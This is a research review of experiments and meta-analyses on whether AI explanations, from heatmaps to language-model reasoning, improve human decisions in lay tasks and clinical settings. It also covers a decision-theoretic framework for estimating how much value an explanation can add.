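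Both experiments fall between levels of the 2017 scale. The participants made the decision themselves instead of predicting the AI's output, and the researchers scored the decision. But the likely users of a fake-review detector are a website's moderators, and the fakes they face aren't written to order by crowd workers. People take the LSAT without AI help, and a participant who misjudged a beer review lost only five cents. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's definitions, these are human-grounded evaluations that measure a decision outcome. They are good evidence about how people respond to advice, but a bank can't use them to estimate what its loan officers would do.

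### Averages across experiments

Two experiments can't show which result is typical. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues included an experiment only if it reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, with enough detail to calculate the size of the difference. They searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. Those papers contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments had several arms or measures. The word "studies" refers to the experiments in the review's abstract but to the papers in a later reanalysis.

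On average, the person and the AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. This is unsurprising given the formula above, because people who adopt some of the AI's answers without being able to tell which are right end up between their own accuracy and the AI's. They therefore can't beat the better of the two.

The average combines two opposite results. In the 249 effect sizes where the AI was better alone, the combination was 0.54 worse than the AI. In the 121 where people were better alone, the combination was 0.46 better than the people. People in this second group would have done worse if they had accepted the AI's answers indiscriminately, so they must have been able to tell, at least partly, which ones to accept. The bird task described earlier is an example.

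Explanations made no significant difference. Compared with the better of the person and the AI working alone, combinations averaged −0.25 with an explanation and −0.21 without. Compared with people alone, they averaged 0.62 and 0.65. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work. The comparison is not enough to support that advice, because the averages with and without explanations come largely from different experiments.

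*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles on classification tasks, three times as many as the only earlier one of its kind. It makes the more relevant comparison, between people who had the AI's output and an explanation and people who had the output alone. In the studies that made this comparison, with 7,706 participants in all, the explanation added only a small gain. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller still. The type of explanation (feature scores, examples or counterfactuals) made no significant difference.

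An earlier experiment had consistent results. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) tested people on two real datasets and found that the AI's predictions generally made them more accurate, but the evidence on whether explanations helped further was inconclusive.

Results on trust look more favorable. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), another meta-analysis, found a significant positive correlation between explainability and users' trust, although the studies varied widely. Someone who read only studies of trust would expect more from explanations than Haag found.

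Most of this evidence concerns older kinds of model. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the review for generative AI. AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, and they will keep adding new papers. The October 2026 version has 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments reported how the AI did by itself. The pattern is much the same as in the 2024 review, although the two reviews share almost no papers. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

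This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The 2026 review treats this as a hypothesis for future experiments to test, since it examined many features of the studies without correcting for the number of tests. As before, experiments that offer explanations may differ in other ways from those that don't, and a gain over unaided people includes the benefit of the AI's answer.

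### Learning when to trust the AI

The weak average effect could result from how researchers run their experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and participants never found out which answers were right. People in such experiments have little chance to learn what an explanation looks like when the AI is wrong.

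Only 10 of the papers had arms in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants had both explanations and this feedback, the human-AI team performed on average 0.30 standard deviations better than its better member, but with explanations and no feedback it performed 0.31 worse. In arms without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

The first of these figures is very uncertain. It comes from 24 effect sizes, and its plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no benefit. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that none of the experiments varied only the feedback. They also count 172 effect sizes with explanations, whereas the original review has 142.

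Bansal and colleagues combined explanations with feedback after every case, and the teams beat both members, which is consistent with this idea. But people who had feedback and no explanation did just as well. A positive average for studies that combine the two therefore doesn't show that the explanations contributed. To show that, an experiment would have to vary both and run long enough for people to learn.

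### Explanations that did improve decisions

The clearest positive result with lay people comes from another study with LSAT questions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* used an AI that answered 60 percent of them correctly and compared four kinds of help, including an explanation written by a large language model.

| What participants saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
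|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Prediction and language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points over the prediction alone. Blind agreement can't explain the gain, because accepting every prediction would have scored 60 percent. When the AI was wrong, people did 20 points better with the explanations, while Bansal and colleagues' participants did worse in such cases.

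The sample was small, with roughly 80 to 90 participants, or about 20 in each arm, judging by the reported test statistics. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, even though the overall difference between the arms is highly significant. In the paper's other task, described at the start of this report, people were no more accurate after seeing the explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory may explain part of the difference between tasks. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check an argument against the text, much as people in the Vasconcelos experiment could trace a route through a maze. But the theory can't explain the whole difference, because Bansal and colleagues' short arguments could be checked in the same way and did not help, and the expert's explanations in the newer study helped much less than the language model's.

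Perhaps the language model's text contained more of the reasoning needed to solve the question. If so, it helped people work out the answer more than it explained why the AI had made its prediction. That would be fine for someone who wants better answers, but an auditor would learn little from it about how the AI works. An experimental arm that showed people the reasoning without the prediction would help to separate these two possibilities.

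A language model's fluency is not enough to improve people's decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, explanations of varying persuasiveness made people rely more on the AI's predictions, but did not improve their average accuracy or make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. People who saw only the prediction already relied on it more when it was correct. The explanations also greatly changed how long people took to decide, which would matter in any job with time pressure.

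*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports another positive result. Among the explanations tested in the experiments described earlier, similar past cases with their true outcomes also helped, perhaps because they gave people evidence about whether the AI was right.

Explanations might also improve outcomes other than accuracy. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) studied parole decisions and found that explanations made them fairer. It warns that judging a team by accuracy alone can encourage unfair decisions, because the most accurate decisions are not always the fairest. A parole board might reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy for a fairer result, but that would count as a failure in an experiment that measured only accuracy.

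## Clinicians: explanations when the AI is wrong

Regulators expect explanations to help clinicians catch an AI's mistakes. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers of medical software to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review its reasoning. A doctor who sees that the model relied on something irrelevant could ignore its advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) used deliberately biased models to test whether clinicians do this.

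### A model that looked at bones

The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) had caused the respiratory failure.

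Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only an AI model's rating of each possible cause of a patient's illness, and 226 to see the ratings with heatmaps of the X-rays as explanations. The explanations were the only planned difference between the two groups. All the clinicians first diagnosed two patients without AI, which gave the baseline. They then diagnosed six patients with AI, using a standard model's ratings for three and a biased model's ratings for the other three.

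The team trained one biased model to estimate age but presented its output as a rating for pneumonia, so it gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted bones, which become less dense with age, even though pneumonia affects the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these explanations obvious and expected participants to notice the fault. Two years earlier, the same group's *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (2021) had suggested that clinicians might recognise when a model takes a shortcut and discount its output.

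At baseline, the clinicians were right in 73.0 percent of their assessments (95 percent confidence interval 68.3 to 77.8). The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, with each kind of help.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who saw only the ratings (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Undoing all the harm would have taken 11.3 points, so a full repair is very unlikely. The heatmaps may have recovered as much as 60 percent of the loss, recovered none of it, or made it slightly worse. With the standard model, the heatmaps' advantage was 1.5 points, with a margin of error of about three points.

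Unlike the explanation in the loan example, the heatmaps gave no sign of increasing overreliance, since both estimates slightly favour them. But they gave far less protection than regulators hope for.

A hospital would also want to know how often a model can fail before it does more harm than good. If a share p of patients get ratings like the standard model's and the rest get ratings like the biased models', the change in accuracy is

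ratings only: 2.9p − 11.3(1 − p)

ratings and heatmaps: 4.4p − 9.1(1 − p)

The first expression is zero at p ≈ 0.80 and the second at p ≈ 0.67. Ratings alone would therefore lower accuracy if more than a fifth of patients got biased ratings. Adding heatmaps would appear to raise that threshold to a third, but this depends on two differences that may be due to chance.

Most of the harm came from clinicians diagnosing conditions patients did not have. To avoid this, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bones, understand that the colours marked what the model had used, conclude that the rating was unreliable, and ignore it. We can't tell from the accuracy figures which of these steps failed. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the heatmap and what it is meant to communicate. The participants were younger than average and took part in an online survey. Radiologists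 might have understood the heatmaps better.

Spotting a model's faults is easier for someone who reviews it before a hospital installs it than for a doctor who uses it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. A reviewer needs to spot that fault only once, whereas a doctor would have to spot it for each patient while also making a diagnosis. After the study, Jabbour recommended validating models carefully to find biased ones before deployment.

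Many mistakes would be harder to see than these. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* warns that the main factors behind a model's correct and incorrect predictions may overlap. For example, a heatmap can be centred on the lungs even when a diagnosis of pneumonia is wrong, so its position would not alert the clinician to the error.

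### Wrong advice about antidepressants

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of wrong advice that looked more plausible. The researchers asked 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. The team included Doshi-Velez, who co-wrote the 2017 proposal, and Gajos, who worked on the cognitive forcing experiments.

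Each clinician saw 17 cases, five without advice and twelve with a simulated AI recommendation. Two thirds of the recommendations were right. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines prefer other drugs. Five specialists had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A clinician's score was the rating of the drug they chose.

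The advice came with one of four kinds of explanation:

- None.
- A placebo, which said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes.
- Four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation.
- Prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
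|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The average score was 0.357 without advice and 0.299 with wrong advice, a significant drop. When Jacobs and colleagues looked at each kind of explanation separately, only wrong advice with a list of features was significantly worse than no advice.

The total drop was 0.095, but 0.059 of it also occurred when the wrong advice came without an explanation. The drop was 0.036 larger when the explanation listed features, and each of the two scores behind that difference has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the experiment doesn't establish whether listing features makes matters worse. It does show that wrong advice can mislead clinicians, and it provides no evidence that any of these explanations protects them.

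Ignoring good advice lowered these clinicians' scores more. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 0.667, but the clinicians averaged 0.356 with advice, about the same as without it. Explaining the correct recommendations made no significant difference either. Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as the work of a different model, so that participants would not form a general view of the AI's accuracy. This gave participants little reason to trust any model, so the results may not apply to a tool that a clinic has used for months.

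Clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug in 5 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for those who were not at all familiar. Greater familiarity was also associated with lower accuracy, higher confidence and higher ratings of the AI's usefulness. As with the fraud analysts, people's opinions of the tool were a poor indicator of how much it helped their decisions.

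### Anaesthesiologists and low oxygen

An earlier and much more positive result comes from Lundberg, who also co-wrote the paper that introduced SHAP. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, tested a system called Prescience. The final version of the paper appeared in the journal Nature Biomedical Engineering in 2018. Prescience estimates the risk that the oxygen level in a patient's blood will fall to 92 percent or lower, and shows which factors raise or reduce that risk. In one example, it put the odds at 2.4 times the normal level:

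0.75 (normal pulse) × 1.4 (shallow breaths) × 1.9 (high body mass index) × 1.2 (other factors) ≈ 2.4

Five anaesthesiologists watched replays of recorded surgery data and estimated the risk that the patient's oxygen would fall, with Prescience's help on about half the cases. Lundberg and colleagues scored the estimates by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which oxygen fell gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

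| Prediction | Anaesthesiologists alone | With Prescience's risk and explanation | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery, for the whole operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During surgery, for the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The gains are large, but no group saw the risk estimate without the explanation, so the doctors may have improved simply by moving towards a more accurate number. Lundberg and colleagues note that when the doctors departed from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right.

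The experiment could also have missed a benefit, because knowing the reason for a risk might improve treatment without improving the risk estimate. For example, an anaesthesiologist can't change a patient's body mass index during an operation but can adjust the ventilator if the breaths are too shallow. The University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018) quotes a claim that the explanations enable doctors to make better treatment decisions, but the participants didn't choose any treatments. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* points out that an attribution identifies a contribution to the model's output, which may not be a cause of the patient's condition, so it isn't necessarily a guide to treatment.

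Lundberg and colleagues estimate that if doctors now anticipate 15 percent of these drops in oxygen, Prescience could help them anticipate 30 percent, or about 2.4 million more a year in the United States. This estimate extrapolates from five doctors and a sample in which oxygen fell within five minutes at about a third of the moments tested. It also counts the drops doctors would anticipate, and they would prevent fewer than that.

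### What healthcare studies usually measure

In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) note that most evaluations measure understanding, trust and performance. Of the 274 healthcare papers they examined in the last stage of their search, 84 had no evaluation with users and another 39 did not evaluate the explanation. After further exclusions, 82 studies remained. The team excluded studies with simulated AI because real models have limitations that designers must take into account. That rule would exclude Jacobs and colleagues' experiment, which needed simulated advice to control when the AI was wrong.

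*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Heatmaps and other feature attributions were often associated with more favourable opinions, but their link to decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations based on examples or medical concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and decisions. The reviewers call this evidence methodologically fragile and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. Lundberg and colleagues' study, which had five anaesthesiologists, would receive that rating.

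### Language models that show their reasoning

Trials that give doctors a language model usually test access to the whole tool. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two such trials. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In the other, doctors with access scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the model's explanations.

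In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. All four groups diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third saw its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, and the fourth saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

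Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw the plain diagnosis. The list of five improved accuracy by only 2.5 points over working alone, which could be due to chance.

However, the researchers used a different prompt for each format, which also changed GPT-4's answers. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases (80 percent) when it reasoned step by step and on 15 (75 percent) when it gave a plain diagnosis. That one extra correct answer could account for up to five points of the radiologists' 7.2-point gain in accuracy.

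Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. In a statistical model that accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with the reasoning. They also compared the groups on only the cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format. On these, radiologists were right 94.0 percent of the time with the reasoning and 89.6 percent with the plain diagnosis, a difference that was not significant. The published percentages suggest that only eight cases met this condition, so the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit.

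They conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors. The figures support this only in comparison with the list of five. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed it 30 percent of the time if it gave its reasoning and 25 to 31 percent of the time if it gave only a diagnosis. If it gave the list, they followed its wrong first choice 63 to 80 percent of the time. The reasoning may have helped radiologists accept correct diagnoses, but there is little sign that it helped them reject wrong ones more than the diagnosis alone did.

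A wrong answer can be more persuasive when it comes with evidence that appears to support it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians were right 70.8 percent of the time alone and 82.6 percent of the time with a language model. The table groups the model's answers by whether the physicians judged that the citation supported the answer.

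| | Citation did not support the answer | Citation supported the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who were wrong adopted the model's correct answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physicians who were right resisted the model's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

The pattern resembles the loan example, with less underreliance and more overreliance. But the comparison depends on the physicians' judgments of the citations, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been harder to recognise as wrong for other reasons. To isolate the effect of the citations, an experiment would have to show the same answers with and without them.

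The effect of explanations may also depend on the user's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diagnosis in which explanations made lay people rely too much on the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its errors. Beginners may therefore benefit most from explanations when the AI is right, but also be harmed most when it is wrong.

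Doctors can also use poor advice without accepting it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked 228 critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made the best choice 56.3 percent of the time, although following every recommendation would have scored only 31.8 percent. They often improved on a poor recommendation by choosing a treatment close to it. Lists of options to consider or avoid, designed to leave more of the reasoning to the physician, did no better. Physicians without advice made the best choice 47.1 percent of the time, and none of the three advice formats differed significantly from that. The experiment did not test explanations, but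 it shows why counting how often doctors agree with an AI is not enough to judge how its advice affects their decisions.

### From a written case to a patient's health

All the clinical experiments above used written or recorded cases. Such cases let researchers include dangerous mistakes and compare every answer with a known standard, but they leave out much of what doctors do. In interviews for Mansi, Kim and Riedl's *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026), doctors said they might respond to an AI's output by calling a pharmacist or the doctor on call. An explanation that prompted such a call might prevent an error in a hospital but make no difference in an online survey.

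A simulation can include some of these actions without risk to patients. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians examined a mannequin and prescribed treatment for sepsis, while an experimenter played the bedside nurse.

Researchers have tested some complete AI tools in patient care. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* describes a randomised trial of a system that warns of low blood pressure during surgery. The median patient spent 8.0 minutes with low blood pressure when the team used the system and 32.7 minutes with standard care. Low blood pressure is a more direct measure of health than a doctor's decision, but patients care about it mainly because it can lead to complications. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* went further and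 measured patient outcomes on hospital wards, although without random assignment. Both studies evaluated a tool as a whole, so neither could show what an explanation adds.

No prospective trial in anaesthesia has compared the same AI with and without explanations on outcomes during or after surgery, according to Wang, Song and Wang (2026) in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*. They add that doctors already rely on monitors whose inner workings they can't inspect, and that medicine adopted general anaesthetics before anyone understood how they worked. A hospital might therefore reasonably use a well-tested model without explanations.

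A trial in live care would need the same arms as the loan example, though withholding a tool that already works might be unethical. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes comparing a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with both an explanation and a statement of uncertainty. The editorial on healthcare explanations adds that the AI's predictions should be identical in every arm, which they were not in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment.

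Measuring decisions in live care also requires someone to judge them. Doctors could review the records later without knowing which arm each patient was in. The researchers could not plant errors as Jabbour and colleagues did, because that would endanger patients. They would have to wait for the AI to make its own errors.

Measuring health would take far more patients. For the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the 5 percent significance level, the number needed in each arm is approximately

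n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients with the outcome in the two arms. Suppose an explanation raises the share of correct decisions from 75 to 80 percent, and one in five of the patients who benefit from a corrected decision survives because of it. If 20 percent of patients would otherwise have died, 19 percent now do. With these invented numbers, the trial needs about 1,100 patients per arm to detect the better decisions and about 25,000 to detect the lives saved. If the question is whether the explanation improves decisions when the AI is wrong, and the AI is wrong for one patient in ten, detecting the same five-point improvement takes about 11,000 patients per arm.

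These numbers assume that researchers can assign each patient separately. In practice, a doctor who has learned from explanations for one patient may use that knowledge for the next, even if the explanation is no longer on the screen. Researchers could avoid this by assigning whole hospitals or individual doctors to an arm, but patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. The required number rises by a factor of

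1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 to 1. With 50 patients per doctor and ρ = 0.02, the factor is about 2, and the trial of survival needs roughly 50,000 patients per arm.

Even a trial of that size could end with no difference in survival and no indication of why. *A qualitative Interview Study Investigating Patient, Health Professional, and Developer Perspectives* recommends using hospital computer logs to track how AI affects decisions as well as outcomes. If the trial also logged when doctors opened an explanation and whether they then changed an order, researchers could distinguish explanations that nobody read from those that changed treatment without helping patients.

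## Putting a value on an explanation before and after a study

When a study finds that an explanation did not help, researchers can't tell from that result alone whether the explanation was poor or the task left nothing for any explanation to improve. Guo and colleagues (2025; revised version presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) propose calculating how much room for improvement a task has before running the study. Researchers can then compare the measured effect with the largest possible one.

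### A biopsy decision

The method comes from statistical decision theory. Researchers first have to write down a decision problem, which has four parts:

- Actions: what the person can choose. In Guo and colleagues' medical example, a doctor either orders a biopsy or doesn't.
- States: the facts that the person doesn't know. The patient either has the disease or doesn't.
- Utility: a score for each combination of action and state. A biopsy scores 1 if it finds the disease and 0 if it doesn't. Skipping the biopsy scores a fixed amount between 0 and 1, here 0.5, because nobody then finds out whether the patient was ill.
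- Information: what the person sees, and how often each kind of case goes with each state.

With these scores, a biopsy is the better choice whenever the disease is more likely than not.

Suppose 1,000 patients fall into three groups (the numbers are invented). Of the 300 with strong signs of a disease in their files, 270 have it. Of the 300 with weak signs, 90 have it, and of the 400 with no signs, 40 have it.

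| Who decides | Biopsies | Biopsies that find disease | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed rule (never order a biopsy) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Doctors with the file and the AI's output | 300 | 210 | 0.56 |
| Doctors with an explanation as well | 350 | 255 | 0.58 |
| Ideal reasoner with the file | 300 | 270 | 0.62 |

The ideal reasoner knows how common the disease is in each group and always picks the action with the higher expected score. Guo and colleagues use this imaginary decision-maker to define the ceiling, and define three values:

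- The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from the information about individual patients. It is the ideal reasoner's score with the file minus the score of the best fixed rule, or 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12.
- The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that people's own decisions don't already contain. An ideal reasoner who saw only the doctors' decisions would copy them and score 0.56. Adding the file would raise the score to 0.62, so the value is 0.06.
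- The behavioral value is the incremental effect of the explanation, measured in an experiment. Here it is 0.58 − 0.56 = 0.02.

Although small, the gain of 0.02 is a third of the improvement that was still possible. At a clinic where the disease rates in the three groups were 20, 10 and 2 percent, the best choice would be to skip the biopsy for everyone, and the theoretic value would be zero. If an explanation made no difference there, we would learn little about its quality.

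An explanation with a low theoretic value can still help. Guo and colleagues point out that people can do worse than the best fixed rule, and an explanation can then improve their decisions by more than its theoretic value. The fraud analysts in the 2024 study were less accurate than a rule of approving every payment. An explanation that led them to approve more payments would have raised their accuracy, but so would telling them to approve every payment.

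The human-complementary value can also be misleadingly low. If doctors ordered biopsies for exactly the wrong patients, an ideal reasoner could get the best possible score by reversing every decision. The file's calculated value would then be zero, even though the doctors could gain a great deal from it.

### Why the ideal reasoner doesn't need the explanation

Most of the explanations described so far are calculated from the input and the model's output. Guo and colleagues prove that such an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. If x is the patient's file, ŷ the AI's output, z the explanation and s the true state, then

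p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ)

The reasoner knows that 90 percent of patients with strong signs have the disease. A SHAP chart made from the same file and output can't change that figure, because the reasoner could have worked out the chart in advance. The best action and its expected score therefore stay the same.

The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. The theorem says that if one source of information can be produced from another without knowing the true state, it can't be more useful than the other for any decision. Anyone who has the file and the output can produce the explanation, and anyone who has all three can ignore it. The file and the output are therefore just as useful without the explanation as with it. The result also holds for a heatmap that highlights randomly chosen words, as long as the random choice has nothing to do with the answer.

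The same reasoning makes the AI's output useless to an ideal reasoner who has everything the model used. Such a reasoner is unusual because it already knows how every pattern in the file relates to the disease, which a predictive model has to learn from data. Guo and colleagues write that offering an explanation assumes the user is irrational, but a perfectly logical doctor who had never seen the hospital's past records could also learn from the AI, simply because the doctor lacks that knowledge.

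In an appendix, they describe how explanations can help more realistic users. One kind of user takes in only part of what the file shows. A list of the most important features may be easier to use than the whole file. Another kind has sound beliefs but doesn't always act on them well. This user can check whether the highlighted features fit what they know and judge how likely the AI is to be right. Someone who values an apartment at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.0 million and considers it 60 percent likely to be right might settle on

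0.4 × $900,000 + 0.6 × $1,000,000 = $960,000

A user who knows nothing about the cases or the AI has no basis for this check, so an explanation has to give them direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the AI is correct.

### Estimating the ceiling from real data

Guo and colleagues estimated the theoretic value of the biopsy task from a public collection of hospital records and chest X-rays. They treated signs of heart dysfunction in blood tests as the disease. They found a gain of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score, so explanations had room to help. However, the biopsy decision was hypothetical, and the records don't show what doctors would have decided.

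Guo and colleagues also asked how well an ideal reasoner could do with only the explanation. Similar patients were more informative than LIME or SHAP scores, but all of these explanations contained much less information than the full file. They warn that this ranking may not match how well the explanations work for people. This measure is an automatic metric like those discussed earlier, and needs the same validation.

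The ceiling is hard to estimate because no two X-rays are identical. If the ideal reasoner treats every image as its own group, it can memorise each patient's diagnosis and get a perfect score. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases and accept a grouping only if the reasoner does about as well on new cases as on the ones used to calculate the probabilities.

Grouping discards detail, so a doctor looking at the original X-ray may see something the group average hides. A high estimate is therefore good evidence that a task has room for improvement, but a low one may only mean that the grouping was too coarse. Information that the doctor has and the dataset lacks, such as how the patient looks, would raise the true ceiling further.

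An earlier version of the paper shows why people's existing knowledge matters. Knowing a house's age, building material and number of bedrooms cut the ideal reasoner's average error in estimating prices by 24.2 percentage points. The same facts cut the error by only 9 points when the reasoner already had a person's estimate, so a researcher who looked only at the first figure would expect too much from an explanation.

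### Two reanalysed experiments and a simulated audit

Guo and colleagues applied the method to Lai and Tan's fake hotel reviews and to Bansal and colleagues' beer and book reviews. For the hotel reviews, heatmaps added 0.10 to people's accuracy over the AI's label alone, pairs of similar reviews added 0.08, and random heatmaps added 0.07. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the real heatmaps may not have been better than the random ones.

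There was plenty of room for these gains. People who saw only the label were about 25 points less accurate than the AI. The AI used only the text of the reviews, so an ideal reasoner with the same text could do at least as well.

But the behavioral value doesn't show how the explanation helped. The random heatmap produced about 70 percent of the real one's gain, so much of the benefit may have come simply from participants following a much better AI more often, as the original results also suggest. The dataset did not include the explanations that participants saw, so Guo and colleagues had to recreate them, which affects their estimates of how much information each explanation contained.

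Explanations had almost no effect in the sentiment tasks, as a researcher using the framework would have predicted. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence already did better than the AI alone. They had little left to gain, and persuading them to follow the AI more often would not have helped. The researchers could have used the calculation to avoid a weak test of the explanations, though they would still have learned that people and the AI complement each other.

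The third demonstration was an audit of a language model. The team trained one model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. A judge saw a prompt and one model's continuation, and had to say whether that model had been trained on toxic or harmless comments. The explanation came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the model's internal activity into 8,192 separate patterns. The judge saw descriptions of the one to five most important patterns.

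The judge was the language model Qwen3-14B, which had also written the descriptions. The results therefore show how one could run such a study, but they are not evidence that explanations help human auditors. Also, only the instructions with explanations told the judge to act as a security analyst, so any difference in accuracy could have come partly from that.

The proof fits an audit less well than it fits a diagnosis, because it assumes the model is known. An auditor doesn't know which model produced the text. An explanation that reports the audited model's internal activity may contain clues that are missing from the prompt and the continuation. Even an ideal reasoner could then learn from the explanation, and the ceiling calculated from the text alone would be too low.

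### Can people check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simpler account of why explanations so often fail. It argues that an explanation helps a person and an AI achieve complementary performance only if it lets the person check that the answer is correct. The highlighted paths in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes did this. Similarly, if an AI names Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence that states it in a reliable encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer immediately.

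Highlighted words in a film review don't allow this kind of check. In Fok and Weld's example, a review praises the special effects and the theme but concludes that the film was terrible. The AI classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlights look reasonable, and a reader has to read the rest of the review to discover the mistake. An explanation also can't fully confirm a prediction about the future.

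A checkable explanation can make even a poor AI useful. Suppose an AI that chooses among 1,000 labels is right 10 percent of the time, and its explanations show perfectly when it is right. A person who is right 80 percent of the time alone would accept those answers and do the other cases unaided, for an expected accuracy of

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%

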